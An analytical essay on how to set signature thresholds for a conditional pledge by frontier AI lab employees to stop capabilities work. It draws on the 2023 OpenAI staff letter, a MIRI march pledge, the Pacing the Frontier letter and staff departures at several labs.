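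The same fundraising experiment suggests one way to make a high threshold seem easier to reach. The university told some households that it had already raised 10% of its goal and others that it had raised as much as 67%. Contributions were nearly six times higher at 67% than at 10%. Organisers of a pledge with a threshold of 300 could collect 200 signatures privately, through people who trust one another, before inviting anyone else. The comparison isn't exact, because donors may take a large early gift as a sign that the project is good, while researchers will mostly care whether the pledge will trigger.

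### Seven hundred signatures at OpenAI

One objection to this pessimism is that more than 90% of a lab's staff have already signed a joint letter. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. By Monday, hundreds of staff had signed a letter saying that they might leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back. In the end, 749 people signed, 97% of the company, and Altman was back within days. The letter had no formal threshold, but it shows that nearly a whole lab can organise itself over a weekend.

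Employees also risked unusually little by signing the letter. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for all of them in a new unit led by Altman, so anyone who carried out the threat would have gone on doing similar work with the same colleagues and boss. The signers also stopped short of promising to resign, writing only that they "may choose to" do so.

Employees also had good reason to sign for the money alone. The press reported that they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at around $86 billion, and that Altman's removal had put the deal in doubt. Anyone afraid of standing out had reason to sign too, because once most of the company had signed, few names were missing from the list. Business Insider later reported that colleagues had pressed people to sign and that many did not want to work at Microsoft.

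Almost none of this applies to a pledge to slow down. Signers would defeat the purpose if they went to another lab and carried on the same work, so no rival can offer them a job to fall back on. The value of their shares depends on the models they would be refusing to build. The 2023 signers were defending their chief executive, but here the chief executive would probably be trying to stop them. Peer pressure could help a pledge in the same way only if the names were visible, and they stay secret until the pledge is triggered.

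The lab's dependence on its staff carries over, as does the speed at which people join once they believe their colleagues are joining. The 2023 letter shows that a lab's employees can coordinate when their interests and loyalties align. But 97% is a poor guide to how many would give up money to oppose their employer's main business.

### The march that needs 100,000 people

One existing public pledge has a very high threshold, though it isn't for lab staff. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* invites people to promise to march in Washington for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people. MIRI, a research institute that wants an urgent international pause on frontier AI, asks its supporters to sign. The website's page *March to Stop Superintelligence* says the organisers will schedule the march if 100,000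 people pledge, and will aim to give at least a month's notice. Otherwise they will put their effort into other strategies. They say they set this condition because large marches can be very powerful but small ones can send the wrong message.

By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, up from 711 early in the year. That was about 1% of the target. Another 1,896 had asked to be kept informed. At that pace, the march would be most of a century away. But pledges don't usually grow at a constant rate, and this count is from before the Hugging Face hack and the resignations that followed, which may have brought in many more.

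The low count is less discouraging than it looks, because nobody has promoted the march very hard. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the designer of the pledge page wrote that such pledges are easy to make and that MIRI might decide later whether to promote the march seriously. The immediate goal was to pass 1,000 pledges, enough that people might think the march could happen.

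Some readers wanted a threshold of 10,000. One of them cited Moscow in 2011, where a first rally against electoral fraud made people less afraid and the next one was bigger. The designer answered that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000 and would use up favours from famous people that organisers can ask for only once. The designer also noted that the Moscow protests had started with at least 50,000. Another reader would fly to Washington for 100,000 people but probably not for 10,000, so lowering the threshold would probably lose that person's signature.

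One reader also complained that even with 30 days' notice, they could not make it on more than half of all possible dates. The designer expected most ordinary signers to mean only that they would make a good-faith effort. A lab pledge has the same weakness, with higher stakes. If a quarter of signers don't follow through, 800 people must sign for 600 to stop work, which pushes the threshold further out of reach.

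### What an unfilled pledge is worth

If a march pledge falls short of its 100,000 signatures, the signers and their cause risk little, because nobody expected a crowd that size. A lab pledge that stalls in public is riskier, even though, according to the May 2026 proposal, a failed pledge would still have benefits.

The 2023 pause letter suggests that a pledge that never reaches its threshold could hurt its cause. The letter, from the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and no pause followed. Zvi was glad at first that the letter existed, but he wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that this had been a mistake. By his account, the letter weakened a better statement on extinction risk, and for years opponents used it as "a club with which to browbeat or mock" people who warned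 about AI. He doesn't show how much support the letter lost, and some of the mockery would surely have happened anyway. But a stalled pledge would be easier to mock than the letter, because it would have fallen short of a stated number of signatures.

The number of signatures can look strong or weak depending on the threshold. If 450 people sign a pledge that needs 400, newspapers will report that 450 researchers are stopping work. If the pledge needs 600, a hostile executive can say that it failed, even though the lab has learned that 450 of its staff are prepared to walk out. Managers who see the count at 450 and rising may offer concessions to stop it reaching 600, but they may also use the warning to hire replacements.

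A stalled pledge can also keep people from acting in other ways. Suppose 50 of the 450 would otherwise have resigned publicly, as Jacob Coxon did. They may instead wait for a threshold that is never reached, feeling that they have already done their part. They might wait longer if the threshold is higher.

Organisers could reduce the damage by keeping the pledge itself private, not just the number of signatures, until the count is respectable. Journalists who knew about the pledge would take silence about the count to mean that few had signed. With a private pledge, however, organisers would lose the publicity of a rising tally. An unfilled pledge seems likely to help if the count is large in absolute terms, and to do harm if people mainly remember how far it fell short of the threshold.

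### When no number works

Suppose that at a different lab the protective minimum is 200, the effective minimum is 600 and reachable support is 450. If organisers set the threshold at 200, the pledge will trigger and the signers will probably keep their jobs, but the next model will not be delayed. A threshold of 450 would not delay it either, and would require every reachable signature. A threshold of 600 would never be reached, so nobody would stop work. No threshold would work, so the organisers have to change something else about the pledge.

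Organisers could change the action. A demand to stop all capabilities work needs 600 people because the lab will resist it as hard as it can. A pledge to refuse work on AI systems that build their own successors, but continue all other work, might need only 300 if that research depends on a smaller group. It might also attract signers who think a full stop is too drastic. Making the action easier can backfire, though. If organisers cut the stop from six months to two weeks, support might rise from 450 to 700, but the lab could wait out the two weeks, and perhaps no number of signers would be enough.

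Organizers could change the pool. Inviting staff outside research might bring the total past 600 without adding much delay, in which case the pledge would still fail to slow anything. Inviting people at a rival lab might be more useful, if some of the 550 who won't sign are refusing because they expect the rival to race ahead.

Organisers could instead change the timing. A pledge that gets 450 signatures in a quiet month might get 650 after a serious accident, so they could prepare the website, the legal advice and the first group of signers in advance, then open the pledge while people are still frightened. Waiting is risky, though, if AI agents are taking over more of the research, because the effective minimum would rise. If it rose from 600 by 20 people a month, it would be 840 after a year, and 650 signatures would no longer be enough.

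## Absolute numbers or shares of staff

In a lab with exactly 1,000 researchers, a threshold of 200 signers is the same as a threshold of 20%. But labs differ in size and keep hiring, so organisers have to choose between a number of signers and a share of headcount.

An absolute number is easier to check than a share of staff, because organisers have to confirm that each signer works at the lab but don't need to know how many people work there in total. A signer can also picture walking out with 199 colleagues more easily than with 2% of the staff.

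A share measures how much of a lab's workforce would be missing. If 200 people stop work at a lab of 1,000, it loses a fifth of its staff. At a lab of 10,000, managers could probably cover for the same 200 by moving people from other teams. The larger lab could also fire the 200 with less disruption, so a signer's safety depends partly on the share, even if the number is what reassures her.

### Four rules for the same signatures

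The *Pacing the Frontier* letter is a useful test because people at several labs signed it. On 28 July 2026, the day it came out, Andrew Trask, founder of the nonprofit OpenMined, searched the letter's website for each company's name and divided the number of results by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives his figures as 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9%). The total was 1,095 of 26,259, or just over 4%.

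If each of these signatures had been a pledge to stop work, whether anyone stopped would have depended on how the organisers wrote the threshold.

| Rule | Signatures needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 190 at each lab | 190 at each | Triggers |
| 300 at each lab | 300 at each | Fails, because Google is 101 short |
| 5% of staff at each lab | 279 at Anthropic, 524 at OpenAI, 511 at Google | Fails, because only Anthropic has enough |
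| 4% of all staff at the three labs | 1,051 in total | Triggers with 44 to spare |

The rule of 190 sets the same number for each lab, but that number is 3.4% of Anthropic's staff and less than 2% at the other two. A 5% rule requires the same share of staff at each lab, so it needs almost twice as many people at OpenAI as at Anthropic. It also works for small companies such as Thinking Machines, a start-up from which a few people signed. Thinking Machines might not have 190 researchers, but 5% of its staff would be a handful.

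The 4% rule is a pooled threshold, meaning one total across all the labs. Half the signatures that met it came from Anthropic. In principle, 1,051 Anthropic employees could have met it alone, in which case Anthropic would have lost 19% of its staff while its rivals lost nobody. Organisers can prevent this by setting a minimum for each lab, though a shortfall at any one lab would then delay the pledge at all of them.

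Small disagreements about who counts can also decide the result. A plain-text copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories from the same day lists 191 people at Google, eight fewer than Trask found. Some people may have signed between the two counts, and a browser search can count a person twice because it also finds company names beside the comments. One of the 191 was a security executive at Google Cloud, which is not part of DeepMind. Another was Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October. Without those two, Google would have had 189, one short of the 190 the rule required.

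### How far the letter predicts pledge support

More people signed after the first day. The software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatories in early August, about 17% more than in the plain-text copy. If every lab's count had grown by that proportion, Google would still have been short of 300, and neither Google nor OpenAI would have come close to 5%.

Signing was also a small commitment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the signers weren't asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". One OpenAI signer whom Zvi quoted was "not in favor of stopping", while another, Leo Gao, thought that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Both count equally toward the total. Only 70 of the 1,134 people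 on the first day's list had left a public comment, so nobody can tell which of the others would be likely to pledge.

Zvi admired the letter partly because its wording let people sign without believing a slowdown was needed yet. He thought it went about as far as it could without losing signers. If one in five signers also pledged to stop work, which is only a guess, the pledge would have 109 people at Anthropic, 70 at OpenAI and 40 at Google, too few to trigger any of the four rules.

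Management's attitude weakens the comparison further. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders. Both companies gave CNN supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment and Google had not replied when *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) was published. Anthropic employees who signed the letter were agreeing with their chief executive, which they probably would not be doing if they signed a pledge.

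Management's approval may explain some of the gap between Anthropic's 9.8% and Google's 1.9%. Anthropic's staff may also be more worried about AI, or the people collecting signatures may have had more friends there. Trask's shares don't distinguish between these explanations, so they are a poor guide to which lab would be hardest to organise.

Even with this much approval from above, 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, almost a quarter, signed anonymously. Some of them may dislike publicity. But more people will want to hide their names on a pledge their employer opposes than on a letter it supports. Anonymity also makes the total harder for outsiders to trust, because they can't check that an anonymous signer from Meta works at Meta.

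The share of staff who signed the letter may understate support. Zvi thought that its organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers had signed. Junior staff who never heard about the letter, or heard about it a week late, still count in the denominator, so a share of 1.9% doesn't mean that the other 98.1% considered the letter and refused.

### Who publishes a headcount

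Someone using a share has to find the denominator, and the difficulty is different at each of the three labs. Anthropic is the easiest. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, it reported a workforce of 5,300 on 30 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. LinkedIn had shown 5,567 two months earlier, when the company was probably smaller. LinkedIn's count is based on people's own profiles, so it can include contractors and former employees who haven't updated theirs, and it misses anyone without a profile.

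Anthropic's 546 signatures are 10.3% of its staff by the company's own headcount of 5,300, but 9.8% by LinkedIn's. Both shares meet a 5% threshold, but only the first meets a 10% threshold, so organisers would have to say in advance which source they will use.

No official headcount for OpenAI appears to be public. Organisers could instead use LinkedIn or the staff figures in a database by the research institute Epoch AI, which is linked from its page *Leading AI companies*. A wrong estimate matters most when the number of signatures is close to the threshold. If OpenAI actually had 9,000 employees in July, a 5% rule would have required 450 signatures instead of 524, but 350 would have been too few either way.

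Google is the hardest case. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports a total for the whole business, which was about 180,000 when Google fired the Nimbus protesters. The 199 signers are about 0.1% of that, which is almost no help in estimating how much AI research would stop. Trask used DeepMind's headcount instead, but the website listed most of these signers only as working for Google, and some of them were outside DeepMind. Dividing signers from all of Google by DeepMind's staff overstates the share. Meta has the same problem, because the 62 signers on the first day's list were spread across a company that mostly does work other than AI research.

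In a union election, a public body settles disputes over who belongs to the group. Before DeepMind's London staff vote on recognition, the Central Arbitration Committee and the parties have to agree on who is included. Organisers of a secret pledge can't ask Google for a staff list, and they have no official to settle such disputes.

Signers who aren't on a lab's payroll raise a similar question. One Anthropic signer gave his job as consultant, and one of the names under OpenAI belonged to an executive at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company. Official headcounts normally leave such people out, so if organisers accept signatures from consultants, they should also add consultants to the denominator, or they will overstate the share. If they report only the number of signers, they just have to decide whether a consultant's signature is worth having.

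Shares can also reveal which lab is behind a masked label. If the website in the May 2026 proposal reported that the 27 signatures under "Org. A" were 0.5% of that lab's staff, anyone could work out that the lab has about 5,400 employees. That is close to Anthropic's headcount and about half of OpenAI's. To keep labs anonymous, organisers would have to publish either the tallies or the shares, but not both.

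### Hiring and departures

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. A group of 190 signers would have been 20% of the staff at the first date and 3.6% at the second. The company grew by an average of 8% to 9% a month over that period. If it kept growing at that rate for six months after a pledge opened, and nobody signed or withdrew in that time, a group that started as 10% of the staff would end as 6%. Few companies can keep growing that fast, but even at half that rate the share would fall below 8%.

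Some declines in the signers' share of staff are misleading. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in vacancies at leading labs for go-to-market roles, which include sales and marketing. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 1,000 other staff, and 200 researchers, or 10% of the company, sign a pledge. If the lab then hires 500 salespeople, the signers' share drops to 8%, although their walkout would still remove a fifth of the researchers. Counting only researchers would avoid this, but it requires deciding who is a researcher.

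Departures reduce the number of signers directly. The first day's list included Jacob Coxon under Anthropic, six weeks before he resigned. The May proposal's rule for leavers would have removed both him and Liguori from the count.

Ordinary turnover would remove many more. According to *#2 AI Labs*, a forum copy of a report on hiring, 80% of people who joined Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If signers left at a steady pace matching these figures, Anthropic would lose about 30 of its 546 signatures in six months, OpenAI about 33 of its 350 and Google about 12 of its 199. Google would then have 187, too few to trigger the rule of 190.

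These are rough estimates. The retention figures cover people in their first two years, who may leave more often than long-serving staff, and they predate the events of 2026. Signers might leave faster because they are unhappy with their employers, or more slowly if they are waiting for the trigger. The report also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. A signer who moved could sign again at Anthropic, which would leave a pooled total unchanged but lower OpenAI's count by one.

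A share doesn't reflect some of these losses. If 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees have signed and a tenth of both signers and non-signers leave, 90 of the remaining 900 employees are signers. The share is still 10%, but each remaining signer has ten fewer fellow signers. If the lab then fills the vacancies with people who don't sign, the share falls to 9%.

### Freezing the denominator or updating it

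Organisers who set the threshold as a share of staff have to decide whether to measure it against the headcount on the day the pledge opens or the latest headcount. Using the opening-day headcount fixes the number of signatures needed. With a 10% threshold and Anthropic's September headcount, the pledge would need 530 signatures, however many people the company hired afterwards. Signers would know exactly what they had agreed to, and their employer couldn't make the threshold harder to reach by hiring more people.

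The share would still have been useful at the start for setting a proportionate number for each lab. But a fixed headcount goes out of date. If Anthropic grew by 20% to 6,360 people, 530 signers would be only 8.3% of the staff. If most of the new hires were researchers, the walkout would do less damage than the organisers had planned.

Updating the denominator keeps the share accurate, but it also means a pledge can trigger because the lab shrank. Suppose 500 people have signed a 10% pledge at a lab of 5,300. They are 9.4% of the staff, so the pledge has not triggered. The lab then lays off 400 people who hadn't signed. The same 500 signers are now 10.2% of the staff, and all of them are due to walk out even though nobody else has signed. Many would feel tricked, especially if they had signed expecting 529 others to walk out with them.

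Frequent revisions could also reduce trust in the organisers. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reported that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for when their models required caution, then moved them as competition increased. Employees who have watched their managers do this will want to know who can change the number in a pledge, and when.

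A reasonable compromise is to let the threshold rise with headcount but never fall. Organisers would recalculate it only on dates announced beforehand, such as when signatures come up for renewal, and use the same source each time. If LinkedIn overstates a lab's headcount by 5% on both dates, it still gives the right growth rate. At 6,360 employees, Anthropic's threshold would rise from 530 to 636. Few existing signers would object to the rise. But if the new hires were mainly salespeople, the organisers would need 106 more signatures for a walkout that would have slowed research just as much with 530.

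## All staff or key researchers

A threshold set as a share of all staff gives a salesperson's signature as much weight as a researcher's. The May 2026 proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* uses this wide pool, counting "employees" of each lab whatever their jobs. A narrow pool would count only key researchers, the staff whose absence would delay frontier model development most.

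### The claim about a dozen researchers

The case for a narrow pool is that very few people can build a frontier model, so organisers need only those few. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that an AI company would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out. He argued that good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable, so companies would hate to fire dozens of them at once.

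The hiring war of 2025 suggests that companies agree with him. 이's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* reports that Meta offered more than $200 million over several years to Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on foundation models (large general-purpose models). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that frontier research needs the smallest group able to hold the whole system in their heads. A recruiter in the same article estimated that 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, could build and deploy a foundation model. In China, a headhunter told 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* that only 200 people could lead a large pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

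However, recruiters have an interest in describing talent as scarce, and what a lab pays to poach a researcher doesn't measure how much her absence sets back her old lab. Part of what it pays for is what Chinese researchers call the "recipe", meaning knowledge of which data, settings and tricks worked and which failed. ByteDance made rapid progress on models that handle images and video after it hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba, but Alibaba still had its own recipe. A researcher who stays home under a pledge takes nothing to a rival, so her lab loses only her work.

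Several companies have lost roughly as many people as Alexander had in mind and kept operating. About a dozen key researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation in 2025, when its core model team had only 50 to 60 members. Apple promoted an insider to Pang's job, added several managers between him and the researchers, and later replaced its head of AI. In January 2026 it announced that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini. The departures may have pushed Apple towards that decision, but it had fallen behind before Pang left.

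DeepSeek is a better test because it builds its own frontier models. Its V4 technical report marks ten core researchers among nearly 300 authors as having left, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). DeepSeek still finished V4, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described keeping the team stable as possibly the company's biggest risk.

At Google, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to found a start-up. All three people who had led Gemini had now left. Alphabet lost $186 billion in market value that day, according to VietTimes' *Vì sao hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta*. The fall in value reflects investors' fears and doesn't measure how much the work slowed, but press reports had already blamed earlier departures and low morale for part of the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro.

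People who leave one at a time give managers a chance to adjust. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its models, lost nearly 70 specialists in a year, or about six a month. Twelve people who stopped work on the same morning, halfway through a training run, would surely do more damage than twelve who left over a year. But a lab can expect people on a temporary stoppage to come back, so it may just wait.

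A small group can win concessions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers whose public criticism was changing company policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Researchers also said they had helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, though OpenAI's spokesperson attributed those decisions to what the company saw in its own technology. None of these concessions slowed the development of a model. Alexander claimed only that a company would want to negotiate, and the evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't show that twelve people could stop capabilities work.

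Twelve people are also few enough to buy off. When Meta was recruiting from OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI's executives talked day and night with staff who had offers, and adjusted those employees' pay. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed in October, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could pay twelve researchers $100 million each for less than 1% of that. Someone who expects AI to kill her family might refuse. But if the threshold is twelve and only twelve have signed, the lab needs only one to accept.

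The most sought-after researchers may be unusually hard to sign up. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reported that some of them expect AI to take over part of their work and want to make their money before their bargaining power shrinks.

### What the rest of the staff add

A wide pool offers safety in numbers, and a lab would also find it harder to buy off hundreds of signers than twelve.

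A wide pool also looks more legitimate. If twelve very highly paid people halted a lab, its executives could dismiss them as a clique. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That complaint would be harder to make about a tenth of the company, including lawyers, recruiters and engineers.

Some staff outside research, such as the engineers who keep training runs going, could in principle interrupt the work directly. They could probably delay the start of a run more easily than they could stop one already under way. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or once every three hours. Automation handled almost all of these interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times.

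The number of strikers matters most when they do the work they want to stop. In November 2026, Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Academic Workers Begin Strike* reported that some 6,500 teaching and research employees had joined the picket line, emptying laboratories and classrooms. Twitter, by contrast, kept running after mass layoffs. In an interview with Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, the organiser JS Tan recalled that Elon Musk fired 80% of its workforce after taking over. Running an existing product takes fewer people than building a new one, but a lab could similarly lose much of its sales, support and legal staff for a few months without delaying its next model.

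### Ten per cent of staff and no key researchers

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, including 200 key researchers, and organisers set the threshold at 10% of all staff. The 4,800 employees who are not key researchers could supply all 500 signatures. If they did, newspapers would report that a tenth of the lab had walked out, although all 200 key researchers were still working.

If key researchers signed at the same rate as everyone else, 20 of them would stop, but they may well sign at a lower rate. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warned that people training frontier models would find a pause stressful, and might ignore it or move to another company. That post was about pauses ordered by management, but an employee pledge wouldn't have much effect unless the same people signed it.

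Organisers could fix this by requiring 500 signatures in total, including at least 60 from key researchers. Or they could count a key researcher's signature as ten points and anyone else's as one, and set the threshold at 1,000 points. The table compares these rules with the original one.

| Who signs | 10% of staff | Weighted count | Two-part count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 other staff, no key researchers | Triggers | Fails with 500 points | Fails |
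| 440 other staff, 60 key researchers | Triggers | Triggers with 1,040 points | Triggers |
| 1,000 other staff, no key researchers | Triggers | Triggers with 1,000 points | Fails |
| 100 key researchers, no other staff | Fails | Triggers with 1,000 points | Fails |

Enough signatures from other staff can still substitute for those of key researchers under the weighted count, as in the third row. Organisers could prevent this by raising each key researcher's weight to 50 points and the threshold to 5,000, because all 4,800 other employees could not reach it alone. But then 60 key researchers would need 2,000 other signers instead of 400, which is probably more than organisers could get.

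The two-part count is easier to understand and always guarantees 60 key researchers. But 141 key researchers can block the pledge by not signing, however many other people want it. It also fails in the last row, where half of the lab's key researchers are ready to stop. Organisers could let 100 key researchers trigger the pledge by themselves. A signer from the legal department might then walk out with 100 researchers and almost nobody else, so organisers should warn her of this before she signs.

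A public tally can expose people under either rule. If a weighted total jumps from 640 to 650 on the afternoon a well-known researcher has lunch with an organiser, her manager may guess that she signed. Publishing the total only once a month, rounded down, would make guessing harder.

Organisers could also count by team. Suppose the 200 key researchers work in five teams of 40, and the next model needs all five. If 40 signers are spread evenly, each team loses eight people and can probably cover for them, but if all 40 are on one team, that team's work stops. A rule could require 30 signers in at least one team, as well as 500 in the whole lab. But managers can break up teams or move people between them, much as Apple changed reporting lines after Pang left, so organisers would have to keep revising the rule.

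### Drawing the list

A two-part or weighted count needs a list of key researchers, and job titles barely help identify them. On the first day's list of *Pacing the Frontier* signers, a very common title was "Member of Technical Staff". The people with that title included Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and several people who work on pretraining. Jan Leike, one of the best-known safety researchers, was listed without a title.

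The author list of a technical report is more objective, but DeepSeek's had nearly 300 names, and authorship doesn't show who would be hardest to replace. Pay would be a better guide if organisers could see it. Recruiters seem able to identify key researchers without it, since a ByteDance recruiter told 华尔街见闻 that the company had drawn up a list of a few hundred core researchers to pursue in 2024. Staff inside a lab could presumably draw up a similar list of their colleagues.

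If organisers published a list of key researchers, rivals would know whom to hire and managers would know whom to watch or pay more. People left off might also take offence and refuse to sign. The list therefore has to stay secret, but then signers can't check it. Organisers who wanted to reach 60 might add several existing signers to the list.

One remedy is to finish the list of key researchers before anyone can sign. Organisers could ask a few trusted people on different teams to name the colleagues whose absence would delay the next model most, and include anyone named by at least three of them. A lawyer outside the lab could hold the list and confirm only whether the pledge had met its threshold. This method would still favour famous people over a little-known engineer who alone understands a crucial piece of software, and the lawyer would become a target for anyone trying to steal the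 list.

### Managers, executives and contractors

US labour law excludes managerial employees, who help set their employer's policies, as well as supervisors. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1974, and in 1980 it applied the exclusion to professors at Yeshiva University because they largely ran its academic affairs. A senior researcher with no direct reports might fall into this group if she helped decide which model the lab trained next. Job titles don't settle the question here either, although a few Anthropic signers of the July letter had "(Manager)" after their titles.

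Managers who do or direct essential technical work should count towards the floor of 60, because their absence would slow the lab. They shouldn't count towards the total of 500, because that number is meant to protect signers, and the lab can fire managers more easily. They also shouldn't ask their own staff to sign. An employee may find it hard to refuse her boss, and if she signs under pressure, she is unlikely to keep the pledge when it is triggered.

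Executives should not count at all. Dario Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but on Zvi's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. So an executive's signature is no evidence that the company will stop. Executives are also the people signers most need to hide from. Executives who want a slowdown can publicly promise one on the company's behalf.

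Contractors can outnumber the staff. In September 2026, about 14,000 security officers at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorised a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They work for agencies such as Allied Universal and Securitas, and their number is more than half the combined LinkedIn headcount of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a pledge counted the guards, they alone could trigger a stop to capabilities work, although none of them does that work.

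A strike by guards or cleaners could make a lab's offices hard to use, and organisers might welcome their support. But organisers should publish that support separately and count only people on the lab's own payroll. This rule would exclude some consultants who do important research, though that seems acceptable if it makes the count easy to understand.

### People who join, leave or lose their jobs

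The May proposal requires signers who leave the lab to withdraw. This makes sense even for someone who left in protest and whose absence already hurts the lab, because the remaining signers agreed to act alongside a certain number of colleagues, and she is no longer a colleague.

The same rule would be a mistake for signers the lab fires. Suppose the threshold is 500, 502 people have signed, and the lab learns three of their names. If fired signers stop counting, the lab can bring the total down to 499 by dismissing those three. Organisers could prevent this by counting fired signers until the next renewal date. The others would then walk out with slightly fewer colleagues than they expected, and the pledge should say so.

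New employees could sign immediately but count toward the threshold only after a month or two, which would make it harder for a company to fill the pledge with people who plan to back out. Organisers should also review the list of key researchers at each renewal, because a researcher who was essential to one model may have little to do with the next.

### When safety staff sign first

The people who worry most about AI are the most likely to sign early, and many of them work on making it safe. At least 35 signers on the first day's *Pacing the Frontier* list gave a job or team in safety, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or a closely related field. Only about a dozen named pretraining or reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards). Most signers named no team, and safety staff may have been more willing to name theirs, so the real gap could be smaller.

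Suppose 250 of the lab's 5,000 employees work on safety, and the pledge takes effect once 500 employees sign. If 200 safety staff and 300 others sign and then stop all work, the lab loses 80% of its safety staff and about 6% of everyone else. It could then release its next model nearly on time with far fewer people checking it.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024. The company had created its Superalignment team the year before to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In May, the team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left. Leike wrote publicly that products had taken priority over safety and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Within days, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

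More people left that summer, and in August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the company's roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AI had gone. In September, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, so the departures had no visible effect on its capabilities work. Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of May. VietTimes reported that by June 2026 more than 15 former key OpenAI employees held important positions at Anthropic, including seven who had worked on safety.

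The departures did have some benefits. The Spokesman-Review reported that many critics saw them as a rebuke to OpenAI's leaders. They also drew attention to agreements that discouraged former staff from criticising the company, and OpenAI said it would release people from those agreements. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to protect staff who raise concerns (Stars and Stripes, 2024). It is also unclear how much the team could have restrained OpenAI by staying, since Leike had complained that the team was already short of resources.

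Supporters of a pledge can reply that only capabilities work needs to stop. Leike and his colleagues could have signed the pledge in the May proposal and kept working after it triggered.

But in the example, only 300 of the 500 signers would then stop work. Organisers should therefore leave safety staff out of both counts, or the pledge will take effect with too few people stopping work to slow anything. Safety staff could instead promise not to fill in for colleagues who have stopped. That would be a sacrifice, because managers short of researchers would probably turn to them first.

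The pledge would also have to define safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly from safety researchers and then helped turn language models into successful chatbots. A lab could relabel a capabilities project as safety work and ask signers to continue it, so organisers would need to list the forbidden tasks before the pledge is triggered.

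Even a carefully written list doesn't remove the selection effect entirely. If the most worried capabilities researchers stop work, the least worried will be left. A safety team that stays at work would have to persuade them to delay a launch or run another test, with fewer sympathetic colleagues to help.

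## One lab or several

When a pledge triggers inside a lab, the least worried people keep working. The same can happen between labs. If organisers open a pledge only at the lab with the most worried staff, and it works, every other lab carries on.

The argument for covering several labs is that rivals are close behind the leader and wouldn't slow down if it paused. If so, a pause by one lab either gains little time or lets a less careful company take the lead.

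### How close the rivals are

The leading labs are often only weeks apart. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Over the next two years or so the lead changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A lab may lead for longer than that, because the model that overtakes its leading model can be its own.

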